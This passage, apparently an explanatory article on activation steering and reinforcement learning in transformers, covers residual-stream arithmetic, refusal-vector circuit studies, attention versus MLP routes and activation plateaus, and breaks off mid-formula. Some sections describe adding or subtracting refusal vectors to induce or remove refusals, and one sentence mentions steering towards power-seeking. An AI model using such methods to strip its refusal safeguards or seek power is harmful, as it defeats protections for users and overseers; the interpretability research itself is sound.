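# How Steering and Reinforcement Learning Change a Language Model's Internal Representations During Generation

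## What does it mean to control a model's internal representations during generation?

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it processes the text so far through a series of layers, which compute long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers treat these activations as the model's internal representations because they must contain whatever information the model has computed about the topic, the tone or the question.

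Most people control a model by rewording the prompt, but it is also possible to change the model's activations directly. Steering does this by adding a fixed list of numbers (a vector) to the activations while the model writes, without changing its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Reinforcement learning usually works more slowly, by scoring the model's outputs and adjusting the weights so that the model later computes different activations by itself. Explaining how both techniques change behaviour requires some knowledge of the transformer, the network design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

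### From text to the next token

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. A program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. The probability of a whole text is therefore the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). Each chosen token becomes input for all the later ones, so a different first word can lead to a different answer.

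Within one run of the network, each token has its own vector. In the smallest GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, that vector has 768 numbers. It starts as an embedding, a learned list of numbers for that token, and then passes through the layers. A layer does not overwrite the vector but computes updates and adds them on. The running sum is the residual stream. If h stands for the stream as it enters a layer, the layer performs two additions:

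h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and h″ goes on to the next layer. The activation at any depth is thus the embedding plus everything that earlier components have added, a point that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, derive by unrolling the equation. A vector that an experimenter adds becomes one more term in this sum, and no label marks it as foreign.

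Attention is the part of the layer that moves information between tokens. A layer has many attention heads working in parallel, and each head computes three shorter vectors, called the query, key and value, from every token's activation. The head takes the dot product of the current token's query with the key of each token up to that point, and converts the results into weights that sum to one, called the attention pattern. The head then multiplies each value vector by its weight, adds them up, multiplies the total by an output matrix and adds the result to the current token's stream.

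The query and key matrices (the QK circuit) determine where information comes from, and the value and output matrices (the OV circuit) determine what gets copied. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats the word "Aunt". The QK circuit picks out the word that followed the first "Aunt", and the OV circuit copies "Sally". An added vector could in principle disturb either circuit.

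The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each token separately. It expands the token's vector into a larger set of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each, and projects the result back down. The original transformer used ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Ferrando and colleagues interpret each of these hidden numbers as a pattern detector that, when its pattern is present, makes the MLP add an associated vector to the stream. With ReLU, a perturbation that leaves a detector below zero has no effect through that detector, but a slightly larger one may switch it on, so doubling a perturbation need not double its effect.

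Modern models also normalise the stream before each attention block and each MLP. The usual operation, LayerNorm, subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned scaling. A common variant, RMSNorm, skips the subtraction. In both cases the component receives a vector of standard length, apart from the learned scaling, so its input depends mostly on the stream's direction and little on its length. The effect of a steering vector therefore depends on its length relative to the stream's. A vector of length 5, added at right angles, turns a stream of length 10 by about 27 degrees but a stream of length 100 by only about 3 degrees.

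After the last layer the model normalises once more and multiplies by the unembedding matrix, which has one column per token in the vocabulary. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, writes this final step in one line:

y = Softmax(LN(h) W)

where LN is the normalisation and W the unembedding. Each token's score, its logit, is the dot product of the final vector with that token's column. The softmax exponentiates the logits and rescales them into probabilities. Adding 1 to a token's logit therefore multiplies its odds against any other token by about 2.7. But if the program always takes the most probable token (greedy decoding), a shift smaller than the leading token's margin leaves the choice as it was.

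### Adding a vector

Steering replaces an activation h with

h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α the steering strength. A negative α pushes the opposite way. The experimenter also chooses the layer and the token positions at which to add it.

The most common way to compute v is the difference in means, which is the average activation on texts that have some property minus the average on texts that lack it. As an invented example, suppose activations had only two dimensions. Two polite texts have activations (4, 3) and (6, 1), with mean (5, 2). Two rude texts have activations (1, 0) and (3, 2), with mean (2, 1). The steering vector is then v = (5, 2) − (2, 1) = (3, 1).

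Suppose that a later part of the network scores politeness with a linear readout equal to twice the first number plus the second. The polite mean scores 12 and the rude mean 5, so the midpoint, 8.5, is a sensible dividing line. A new activation, (1, 2), scores 4. Adding v at strength 0.5 moves it to (2.5, 2.5), which scores 7.5, still on the rude side. At strength 1 it moves to (4, 3), which scores 11. In general, adding v at strength α raises the score by 7α, because the dot product of the readout (2, 1) with v is 7, so the activation crosses the line at a strength of about 0.64. A different readout, the first number minus three times the second, stays at −5 at any strength because its dot product with v is zero.

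This arithmetic is exact for a linear readout at the layer where the vector is added. The attention, normalisation and MLP operations that follow are all nonlinear.

The recipe also assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model represents a concept as a direction in activation space. Adding the direction then strengthens the concept, and an activation's dot product with the direction measures how strongly the concept is present. The strong version of the hypothesis applies to all concepts and the weak version only to some. Barez and colleagues support the weak version with evidence that linear readouts work across many models and that single vectors change behaviour. They also list counterexamples, such as concepts that seem to lie on curved surfaces, and treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation in some settings. Even if a vector makes a model refuse requests,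 the network may also represent refusal in other ways elsewhere.

Changing one concept without affecting others is even harder if a model uses more concept directions than it has dimensions, as many researchers suspect (the superposition hypothesis). In the two-dimensional example, at most two directions can be at right angles, so a third concept's direction would have to overlap with at least one of them. If it overlaps with the politeness direction, a push towards politeness would also shift the third concept's reading.

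A direction that is good for detecting a concept may be only mediocre for steering the model. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested difference-in-means vectors for both uses on two of Google's Gemma 2 models. The vectors were among the best methods for detecting concepts. For steering, prompting beat every other method, and fine-tuning came second.

The technique is only a few years old. *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022) used an optimiser to search for a vector that would make a frozen GPT-2 produce a given sentence. Subramani (2026) looks back on that work in *Harnessing the Latent Space* and reports that a single vector, added at one middle layer and only at the first step, recovered the sentences almost perfectly, scoring 99 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap. A vector added just before the unembedding scored under 7.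 A plausible explanation is that a constant added at the end favours the same tokens at every step, whereas the layers after a middle one can turn it into different words at different positions.

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, dropped the search and subtracted one prompt's activations from another's, such as "Love" minus "Hate". Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (often cited as Rimsky et al.), averaged this difference over many pairs of multiple-choice prompts that differed only in the answer letter. They added the average to the activations at every position after the user's prompt in Meta's Llama 2 Chat models.

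### Training with a reward

Reinforcement learning starts from the model's own outputs. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the basic loop, in which the model receives a prompt and writes a completion, and a second model scores it. For mathematics or code, a program can often check the answer instead. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) note in *ExTra* that the reward is then usually binary, right or wrong.

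The rule for turning scores into changes is the policy gradient. In words: make an answer more probable if it did better than expected, less probable if it did worse, and in proportion to the difference. As a formula:

∇J = E[ A(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x) ]

J is the average reward, x is a prompt, and y is an answer. π(y | x) is the probability the model gives that answer, and E is an average over prompts and sampled answers. The gradient ∇ log π is the direction to change the trainable numbers to make the answer more probable. A is the advantage, which in a simple version is the answer's reward minus the average reward of all answers sampled for the same prompt.

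Suppose the model writes four answers to a problem and only one is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25. Subtracting the average gives the correct answer an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong answer an advantage of −0.25. If all four had been correct, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the problem. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a high reward reinforces an answer only if it is higher than the rewards of other answers to the same prompt.

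The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. In this simple version, the same advantage multiplies every term. When an answer is correct, training therefore raises the probability of both the decisive step and any filler at the start. Only comparing many samples separates the tokens that help from those that happened to be there.

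The formula also doesn't specify which numbers to train. They can be all the model's weights, a small correction to the weights, or just one steering vector.

### Four kinds of control

An experimenter can add a vector to the model's activations from outside, as in the politeness example. The weights stay fixed and the experimenter knows the exact change, but the resulting activation may not resemble any that ordinary text would produce.

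Researchers can instead use reinforcement learning to find the vector. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) froze a model's weights, inserted a vector that started at zero, and trained it with a policy gradient on mathematics problems. This method still adds a vector to the model's internal representations, but nobody decides beforehand what the vector should represent, so researchers have to investigate its meaning after training.

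A reward can depend on the activations themselves. The trainer takes a measurement from them, such as the politeness score above, and rewards a higher or lower reading. If the weights are trainable, the change in activations can differ from one input to the next. However, training may change the reading without changing the property it was supposed to track.

A prompt can also ask a model to change its own activations, for instance by keeping a concept active while it writes about something else. The request is ordinary text, so any change has to come from the model's normal computation. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) studies this ability.

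Researchers use several methods to find out what these changes do inside the network. The logit lens multiplies an intermediate activation by the unembedding matrix to show which tokens already score highest at that layer. Activation patching replaces part of the activations in one run with those from another run and measures how the output changes. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as sentiment, from activations. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to reconstruct each activation from a few directions in a large dictionary. These methods support claims of different strength. For example, a probe can find information that the model never uses.

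### One vector, several outcomes

Steering results vary far more than one would expect from the formula h + αv. In an example from Subramani, a positive-sentiment vector was added to GPT-2 as it reproduced the sentence "the desserts were very bland." Strengths of 0.5 and 1 left the sentence unchanged, perhaps because the rest of the computation outweighed the vector. Strengths of 1.5 and 2 both changed one word, making the desserts "very tasty". The reverse vector, applied to a sentence praising the taste of something, eventually produced "taste is bitter taste is bitter".

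Other vectors change the whole continuation. Turner and colleagues gave a model the opening "I hate you because", which it normally continued with an insult. With the "love" vector, it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". A "weddings" vector, added at the best layer of GPT-2-XL, produced wedding words in more than 90% of continuations, compared with about 2% without it. Steering can also be too strong, and Panickssery and colleagues limited their multipliers because larger ones degraded the text.

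These experiments used different models, layers and ways of building the vector, so a strength of 1 in one is not comparable with a strength of 1 in another. Even for the dessert sentence, where all of these were fixed, the first two steps in strength changed nothing, the third replaced a word and the fourth changed nothing further. An experimenter who knows only h, α and v cannot yet predict whether adding the vector will leave the text unchanged, replace a word or rewrite the answer.

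## How does an added vector reach the model's output?

The residual stream is a running sum, so a vector added at one layer is still part of the sum when the model computes its next-token scores. The layers in between also read the changed stream and write different updates because of it. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) expresses the final stream as

h + αv + R(α)

where h is the stream at the steering layer before the addition, and R(α) is the total of all the updates that later layers write when they receive the steered stream. The term αv acts on the scores directly. Apart from the final normalisation, it shifts each token's logit in proportion to the dot product of v with that token's column of the unembedding matrix. Everything else that steering does goes through R(α), because later layers compute their queries, keys, values and MLP outputs from a stream that now contains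 the vector.

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, traced these routes for one behaviour, refusal. They subtracted a model's average activation on 128 harmless instructions from its average on 128 harmful ones, and added the resulting vector at every token of the prompt and the response. Google's Gemma 2 2B, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B answered at least 99% of harmless test prompts without the vector and refused 97% to 100% with it. The researchers counted any response with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" as a refusal.

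### Tracing the vector through the network

Cheng and colleagues treat the network as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs, with an edge from each component to every later component that reads its output. Activation patching can test an edge by giving the receiving component the steered version of the sender's output while everything else stays unsteered. But Gemma has 8,790 edges after the steering layer and Qwen has 195,865, so testing them one at a time would take far too many runs.

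Attribution patching estimates all the effects together from gradients. For an edge from component u to component w,

score(u → w) ≈ (u_steered − u_unsteered) · G

The first factor is the change that steering causes in u's output. G is the gradient of m, some measure of the steered behaviour, with respect to w's input. This gradient is how fast m would change if that input changed, and Cheng and colleagues average it over ten steering strengths between zero and full.

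Averaging the gradients matters because parts of the network are nonlinear. Suppose steering moves a number x from 0 to 1, and m equals ReLU(x − 0.5). This raises m by 0.5. The gradient at x = 0 is zero, so that gradient alone would predict no effect. Over ten evenly spaced points between 0 and 1, the gradient is zero at the first five and one at the other five, so the average correctly predicts an increase of 0.5.

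Earlier circuit studies typically compared two prompts and looked at a single predicted token. A refusal runs over many tokens, and once the steered and unsteered models have written different words, their activations differ because of the text as well as the steering. Cheng and colleagues therefore feed the same text to both runs. In an invented example, the steered model answers a request for a soup recipe with "I cannot help", while the unsteered model would begin with "Here". At the first position, both runs receive only the prompt, and m is the logit of "I" minus the logit of "Here". Both runs then receive the prompt plus "I", and the comparison moves to the next token. The method skips positions where both runs have the same most likely token, and averages each edge's score over the remaining positions and all responses.

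Adding a vector that turns answers into refusals changed Gemma's most likely next token at only 40,473 of 153,896 positions (about 26%) when the preceding text was the same.

To check the scores, Cheng and colleagues let steering change only the highest-scoring edges (a circuit) and held all the others at their unsteered values. About 10% of the edges (900 in Gemma, 13,500 of 124,441 in Llama and 16,100 in Qwen) recovered 85% of the vector's effect, measured by the difference in logits, not the share of prompts refused. The edges outside a circuit recovered almost nothing by themselves, so the effect seems to be concentrated in a small part of the network.

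### Different vectors, similar circuits

There is more than one way to obtain a refusal vector. For Gemma and Llama, Cheng and colleagues also trained one vector to make the text of refusals more likely, and another to make refusals more likely than helpful answers to the same prompts. The cosine similarity between pairs of these refusal vectors was only 0.10 to 0.42, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are at right angles.

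Their circuits were much more alike. When Cheng and colleagues compared a smaller circuit from one method with a larger circuit from another, the larger one contained about 90% or more of the smaller one's edges. A circuit found with one vector also recovered most of the effect of another. Random circuits twice as large recovered less than 10% of the effect. However, the researchers added all the vectors for a given model at the same layer, so vectors added at other layers may use different edges.

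Vectors that point in such different directions may do the same thing because the circuit responds to only a small part of each one. Cheng and colleagues tested this by setting entries of the vectors to zero, starting with those whose average gradient was smallest. They could zero out about 85% of the entries in Gemma, 88% in Qwen and 96% in Llama and keep most of the effect.

After gradient-based pruning removed 84% of the entries in Gemma's difference-in-means vector, the vector still made the model refuse harmless prompts, and the model answered only 0.5% of them. When the same number of entries were removed at random, it answered 87.5%. Randomly removing up to about 40% of the entries preserved most of the effect, however, so the signal has some redundancy. The entries that survived gradient-based pruning also overlapped across methods more than chance would predict.

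Making a vector sparse can worsen its side effects. On a general text collection, the full vector raised Gemma's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 12.8 to 17.6. The version with 84% of its entries removed raised it to 20.1.

### What an attention head does with a constant vector

Attention could respond to a steering vector by reading from different tokens, or by copying different content from the same tokens. The content that it copies has a simple form. Write s for the steering vector, to avoid confusion with attention values, and h_j for the rest of the stream at token j. The models in this study normalise the stream with RMSNorm. If c_j is one divided by the root-mean-square size of the steered stream at token j, and γ is the list of learned scaling weights, an attention head receives

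c_j (h_j + αs) ⊙ γ

where ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The head multiplies this by its value and output matrices, which combine into one matrix W_OV, and takes a weighted sum over tokens. With A_ij as the attention that token i pays to token j, the output at token i is

Σ_j A_ij c_j (h_j ⊙ γ) W_OV + α (Σ_j A_ij c_j) (s ⊙ γ) W_OV

The first term carries the ordinary content of the text. The factor (s ⊙ γ)W_OV in the second term depends only on the steering vector and the model's fixed weights. Cheng and colleagues call this factor the head's steering value vector. The text can change the number that multiplies this vector, but not the vector's direction.

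Even that number depends little on which tokens the head attends to, because the same steering vector is present at every token and the attention weights sum to one. If c_j is the same for three tokens, attention weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 deliver exactly as much of the steering value vector as weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8.

Some of these vectors are easier to interpret than s itself. In Gemma, applying the logit lens to one of the trained steering vectors gives mostly meaningless tokens, such as "httphttps". Applying it to the steering value vector of one head in layer 16 gives "prohibition", "forbidding", "prevention" and several related words. The results for other heads are less convincing. The top twenty tokens for a head in layer 17 include "never" and "malignant", but most of the rest are unrelated fragments such as "ciudad" and "jButton".

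The algebra for queries and keys is different. Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2025), in *DISCO*, worked out what happens when an experimenter adds a constant directly to each part of an attention head. A constant added to all the values passes straight into the output, as above. A constant added to all the keys raises every attention score for a given token by the same amount, and the softmax cancels it. A constant q added to the queries does change the pattern, because it multiplies the ratio of attention between tokens i and j by

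exp(α q · (k_i − k_j) / √d)

where k_i and k_j are their keys and d is the length of a key. A vector in the residual stream changes queries, keys and values together, so it can shift the attention pattern. Whether the shift matters for refusal is a question for experiment.

### Blocking one route at a time

Cheng and colleagues blocked each route in turn. To freeze the attention patterns, they ran the model without steering on the text so far and stored its patterns. They then ran it on the same text with steering, replacing its patterns with the stored ones, to generate the next token. They repeated this for every token. They froze the values the same way. In two further tests, they removed only the vector's direct contribution, either from the inputs to the value projections (which eliminates the steering value vectors) or from the inputs to the MLPs.

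The table gives the percentage of harmless prompts that each model refused.

| Condition | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full steering | 100 | 97 | 98 |
| Attention patterns frozen | 97 | 86 | 93 |
| Values frozen | 43 | 1 | 51 |
| Steering value vectors removed | 65 | 11 | 81 |
| Vector removed from MLP inputs | 71 | 47 | 38 |

Averaged over the three models and both directions of steering (adding refusal and removing it), freezing the attention patterns caused a drop of 8.83 percentage points. Freezing the values caused a drop of 64 points, removing the steering value vectors 47, and removing the direct effect on the MLPs about 45. These drops can't be added together as separate shares of one total, because the routes feed into each other. A head's output is part of the input to the MLP in the same layer and to every later layer.

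The edge scores support the same conclusion. Among the most important edges for the difference-in-means vector, 50% to 56% lead into MLPs and 16% to 32% into attention values. Queries and keys together receive none in Gemma and under 8% in the other two models. The remaining edges, a third of the top edges in Gemma, go straight to the model's final scores.

I would not conclude that attention patterns are irrelevant to refusal, though.

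Freezing the attention patterns lowered Llama's score on this test by 11 points, and over a third of the edges in the Llama and Qwen circuits lead into queries, though few of those edges score highly. The stored patterns also came from runs in which the model read the refusal written so far, so after the first few words they already reflected that refusal. The experiment therefore tests the vector's immediate influence on attention but leaves in place any influence through words already written.

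### The MLP route

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not look closely at the MLPs, although half of the top edges lead there. The algebra is harder because an MLP's response to a constant vector depends on the text. Adila (2026), in the blog post *pre MLP steering*, gives an approximation for the gated MLPs in many current models, which compute

MLP(h) = W_d [φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h)]

where W_g, W_u and W_d are learned matrices and φ is a smooth relative of ReLU. A small addition δ to the input changes the output by roughly

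W_d [φ′(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h) ⊙ (W_g δ) + φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u δ)]

Both terms contain h, so the same δ can have a large effect on one token and almost none on another. A steering value vector, however, has the same direction regardless of the text.

Models also seem to differ in how much of an added vector's effect passes through the MLP. Adila added vectors just before the MLP, using the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's. This moved a Llama model's answers towards the fine-tuned model's at many layers, but hardly worked in a Gemma model after the first layer. Adding the vectors after the MLP worked in Gemma again, so something inside the MLP was blocking them. Adila suspected the activation function φ, but the terms that depend on it were similar in size in both models, and the cause is still unknown. Adila describes the evidence as limited. The result fits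 with the table above, where removing the vector from the MLP inputs had less effect in Gemma than in the other two models, but the vectors and tasks were different.

Another approach is to trace a vector's effect through individual features, the interpretable directions that sparse dictionaries extract. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) does this for a "bread" vector added at layer 37. The vector activates a feature for food preferences, which feeds through features for sentence structure and question-and-answer boundaries into a feature at layer 60 that is active just before affirmative replies. The "bread" vector therefore makes "yes" more likely, an effect that could not have been identified by examining the vector alone.

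### When the attention pattern does matter

A model can refuse without looking up any particular word in the prompt, but many other tasks depend on finding the right one. In some of those tasks, steering works largely by changing which positions attention heads attend to.

Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, gave Qwen2.5-14B stories in which an object moves while a character is either watching or looking away. The model has to say where the character thinks the object is. A group of 26 attention heads in layers 42 to 46 retrieves the answer, attending mostly to the old location if the character missed the move and to the new one if she saw it. They took the average activation on stories where the character missed the move and subtracted the average on stories where she saw it. Adding the resulting vector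 just before layer 42 made the heads attend more to the old location in stories where the character had seen the move. Subtracting it in stories where she had missed the move made them attend more to the new location.

Resetting the heads' queries to undo the change in attention moved the model's preference back towards its original answer. Copying only the changed queries into an unsteered run shifted the answer in the steered direction, but by less than the vector did. The steering vector is a difference-in-means vector in the residual stream, like the refusal vector, and much of its effect comes from changing the attention pattern.

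*Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (Wu, Hu and Zhang, 2026) provides an even clearer case. It studies looped transformers, which pass their activations through the same layers several times. One of these, Ouro-2.6B, read sentences about people handing on a letter and had to say who held it after eight transfers. It answered 251 of 256 questions correctly with steering and none without. Copying only the steered attention patterns of sixteen heads into the unsteered run raised the score to 248. Copying the unsteered patterns into the steered run lowered it to zero, and copying only the values into the unsteered run did not help at all. In a smaller model that followed paths through graphs, steered patterns recovered only part of the effect, raising accuracy from 39% to 62%. The steering here was a learned linear map, whose effect depends on the activation, so it could do things that a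 constant vector cannot.

How an added vector reaches the output may also depend on what the vector encodes. *Steering Where to Listen* (Lin and Lee, 2026) compared two vectors in models that answer questions about audio. One came from the contrast between two instructions about the same recording, such as focusing on the meaningful part or on the whole. Adding it increased attention to the audio, especially in later layers. The other came from the contrast between having and not having the audio, and at the same strength it left attention largely unchanged. Lin and Lee measured these shifts but did not hold attention fixed to test their effect, so the shifts may not be what changes the answers.

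Some experimenters add vectors only to the queries, so the vectors can affect the output only by changing the attention pattern. Torop and colleagues found that this can steer models towards truthfulness or power-seeking, so attention patterns can influence broad behaviours as well as retrieval. The side effects can be severe. In *Don't Lose Focus*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) tested query steering on Llama 3.1 8B. It raised a truthfulness score from 46 to 66, but accuracy on school mathematics problems, averaged over several steering tasks, fell from 75% to 23%. In one case the steered model wrote that the price of a pizza was missing, although the prompt stated it.

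Luo and colleagues traced much of this damage to attention moving away from the few tokens the model needed. Blocking only this shift brought mathematics accuracy back to 67% and kept the truthfulness score at 66. Blocking changes in attention more broadly also removed most of the steering effect. These results don't show that a vector in the residual stream relies on attention patterns, since it can reach the output by other routes.

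There is less evidence on the refusal side. Sinii and colleagues found that a vector trained with reinforcement learning for mathematics, added before the last layer, also leaves attention patterns largely intact. For emotional tone, *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) shows that silencing certain heads weakens the expressed emotion, but silencing a head removes both its attention pattern and its values, so the result doesn't separate their effects. The most plausible reading so far is that attention patterns matter when steering has to change which part of the text the model uses, and matter less when it adds the same tendency everywhere. Freezing the patterns for many concepts in one model would test this much better than comparing these studies.

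### Routes the model would not normally use

An edit to a model's activations can reach the output by different routes, even in two very similar tasks. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, fine-tuned models to track a state through a series of moves and write it down after each one. They then edited the activation at one written state without changing the visible text. In two versions of the task, which had different rules for combining moves, the model applied the next move to the edited state 80% and 91% of the time. The edit was at a single token, so attention had to carry its effect to the next token. In the first version, cutting one attention connection in layer 22 removed 94% of the effect. In the second, no single component accounted for more than 24% of it.

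Those edits changed a value that the model then used in its usual way, but ordinary steering does not necessarily work like this. Shih and colleagues built vectors for two language tasks, changing present-tense verbs to past tense in a Qwen model and translating English into Spanish in a Llama model. They compared prompts whose examples demonstrated the task with prompts whose examples had scrambled answers. Transplanting only the steering-layer activation produced by the good examples had less than 2% of the effect of transplanting the activations at that layer and all later ones. If steering worked by recreating that activation, the single-layer transplant should have worked too.

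The steering vectors produced far more of that effect, 54% in Qwen and 82% in Llama, but they were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference between the two kinds of prompt. When scaled down to that length, they had almost no effect.

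## Why do many small perturbations have almost no effect?

When Subramani added a positive-sentiment vector to GPT-2 at the two lowest strengths, the sentence about bland desserts did not change. The vector could still have shifted the model's token scores without changing which token scored highest. But researchers have also measured token probabilities and late-layer activations directly, which would reveal even a slight shift, and they often find that these barely change. The range of perturbation sizes that produce so little change is called an activation plateau.

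### Measuring a plateau

The usual experiment takes one token's activation **a** at an early layer and rotates it by an angle α towards some direction:

a(α) = cos(α) a + sin(α) ‖a‖ d⊥

Here ‖a‖ is the length of the activation, and d⊥ is the part of the chosen direction perpendicular to the activation, rescaled to length 1. Rotation keeps the activation's length constant, so any effect comes from the change of direction. The experimenter puts the rotated activation back into the network, runs the remaining layers, and records how far the late-layer activations or the next-token probabilities have moved. Repeating this at increasing angles gives a curve of effect against angle.

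Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, drew such curves for the smallest GPT-2, using ten-token snippets of web text. The model's predictions barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees, a shift of about two-thirds of the activation's length. When they started instead from artificial activations, drawn at random with the same mean and covariance as real ones, the predictions began to change at once. This comparison matters because KL divergence, their measure of change, grows with the square of a small shift and so looks flat near zero in any case. They also suggested that the results may only show that GPT-2 behaves strangely on activations that no text would produce.

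In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) moved a model's activation in a straight line from its value on one prompt to its value on another. In one pair, the first prompt was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the second replaced "very" with "in". The output hardly changed near either end of the line, but jumped from one prompt's output to the other's in between. For prompts with nearly the same meaning, such as a cloud of "mist" and a cloud of "dust", the output changed at a steady rate. They concluded that activation space contains stable regions, with dissimilar prompts in different regions and similar prompts in the same one. The evidence for the link to meaning comes from only a handful of example pairs, and the link was weaker in the larger Qwen2 models.

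The evidence for the jumps themselves is broader, covering 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts. The jumps became sharper with model size and with training, while networks with random weights gave almost straight lines. The plateaus therefore come from something in training rather than from the transformer design alone. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families, with Gemma as an exception. Later work found plateaus in Gemma 2 9B by rotating activations, so the exception may depend on the model version or the measurement.

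### How the layers build it up

Shinkle and Heimersheim (*Activation plateaus*, 2025) looked for the component that causes these plateaus in GPT-2 Large. They interpolated between two prompts' activations and recorded the result at every later layer. Each layer made the flat parts of the response curve a little flatter and the jump a little steeper. The number of layers between the perturbation and the measurement mattered most, although early layers sharpened the curve more than late ones.

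A made-up example shows how small distortions accumulate. Let x be the position between two prompts, from 0 to 1, and suppose each layer replaces x with 3x² − 2x³, which pulls points gently towards the nearer end. Over three layers, a point starting at 0.3 moves to 0.22, then 0.12, then 0.04, while one starting at 0.7 ends at 0.96, so two points that began fairly close together finish near opposite ends. Closer to an end, a push from 0.1 to 0.2 hardly matters, because both starting positions finish below 0.003.

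Shinkle and Heimersheim tested whether attention or the MLPs cause the plateaus by freezing the output of one or the other at its average over the whole path. Freezing the MLPs removed the plateaus completely. The MLPs' outputs were also most sensitive to their inputs right at the jump, where more of their neurons switched on or off. Freezing attention changed the curves little, although attention could in principle have caused the plateaus, since a softmax also flattens out when one score is far above or below the rest. Normalisation does not seem to be essential either, because a version of GPT-2 Large retrained to work without it gave nearly identical curves.

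These results show that the plateaus are in the MLPs but don't explain why training would shape the MLPs this way. One proposed reason comes from the theory of superposition.

### Why a crowded network might need error correction

Under the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so some feature directions overlap. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.1 and the first feature is present at strength 1, a readout for the second will be 0.1 even if the second feature is absent, an error called interference.

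One reading of 0.1 does little harm, but the next layer computes new features from such readings and passes the errors on. If every layer tripled the error, an initial 0.01 would reach 0.81 after four layers, almost as large as a real feature. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in networks made of MLP layers, where each feature is either on or off and only a few are on at a time. It proves that a single MLP layer can shrink the interference by a large factor if the interference starts small. A network of width d that alternates these correcting layers with layers that compute can work with roughly d^1.5 features through a great many steps. Without the correcting layers, the error in this construction could grow exponentially.

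The proof shows only that error correction is sufficient. Later papers often describe it as a requirement, but the proof does not rule out other ways a network could succeed.

A correcting layer has to remove small false readings and leave real features intact, for example by ignoring any reading below a threshold. Random perturbations would then have much less effect than targeted ones. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random vector of length 10 typically has a dot product of about 0.16 with any given feature direction, while a vector of the same length along that direction has a dot product of 10. A threshold of 1 would block the random vector and let the targeted one through.

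The theory thus predicts plateaus. Hänni and colleagues regard the plateaus in GPT-2 as only "weak evidence" for it, since many mechanisms could make a network ignore small changes. The theory also makes a more specific prediction, that plateaus should be shorter along feature directions.

### A first test and its flaw

Heimersheim and Mendel also tried to test that prediction. They used the difference between two real activations as a rough substitute for a feature direction, because that difference should be made up of a limited number of features. Rotating a real activation towards another real one did change the output sooner than rotating it towards a random one.

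*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) reports a problem with this comparison. The direction from the original activation to a target is the target minus the original, so moving along it partly erases the original activation, which has a large effect of its own. When Lee and Heimersheim instead used the difference between two unrelated activations, directions built from real activations had almost the same effect as directions built from artificial ones. Heimersheim has since added a note to the 2024 post saying he is less confident in its result on directions.

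All the sparse autoencoder directions had more effect than directions chosen uniformly at random. But compared with the improved baseline, some had more effect and some had less, depending on the kind of autoencoder and how many directions it used to represent each activation.

### Comparing a direction with its mixtures

In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a network responds more to a perturbation along a candidate feature direction than to one along a mixture of two such directions. If the network has a separate threshold for each feature, splitting a perturbation between two features should make it less effective. They call this predicted pattern feature-specific error correction.

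Most of the experiments perturb the last token of 30 short web texts at layer 2 of Gemma 2 9B and measure how far the activations move at the second-to-last layer. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation at which the median movement exceeds a threshold, set for each pair of directions at half the largest movement that the weaker direction can produce. The movement is therefore already substantial at this angle, but halving or doubling the threshold did not change the conclusions.

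They model the response to a perturbation v as

R(v) = F( Σᵢ wᵢ |fᵢ · v|^p )

where the fᵢ are directions of length 1, each weight wᵢ describes how sensitive the network is to that direction, and F is some function of the total. The exponent p is the quantity of interest. A large p makes one big component count for much more than several small ones.

Now take two directions at right angles and mix them in proportions cos φ and sin φ, so that φ = 0 gives only the first direction and φ = 90° only the second. If α₁ and α₂ are the plateau-breaking angles of the two pure directions, the angle α for a mixture satisfies

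(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)^p + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)^p = 1

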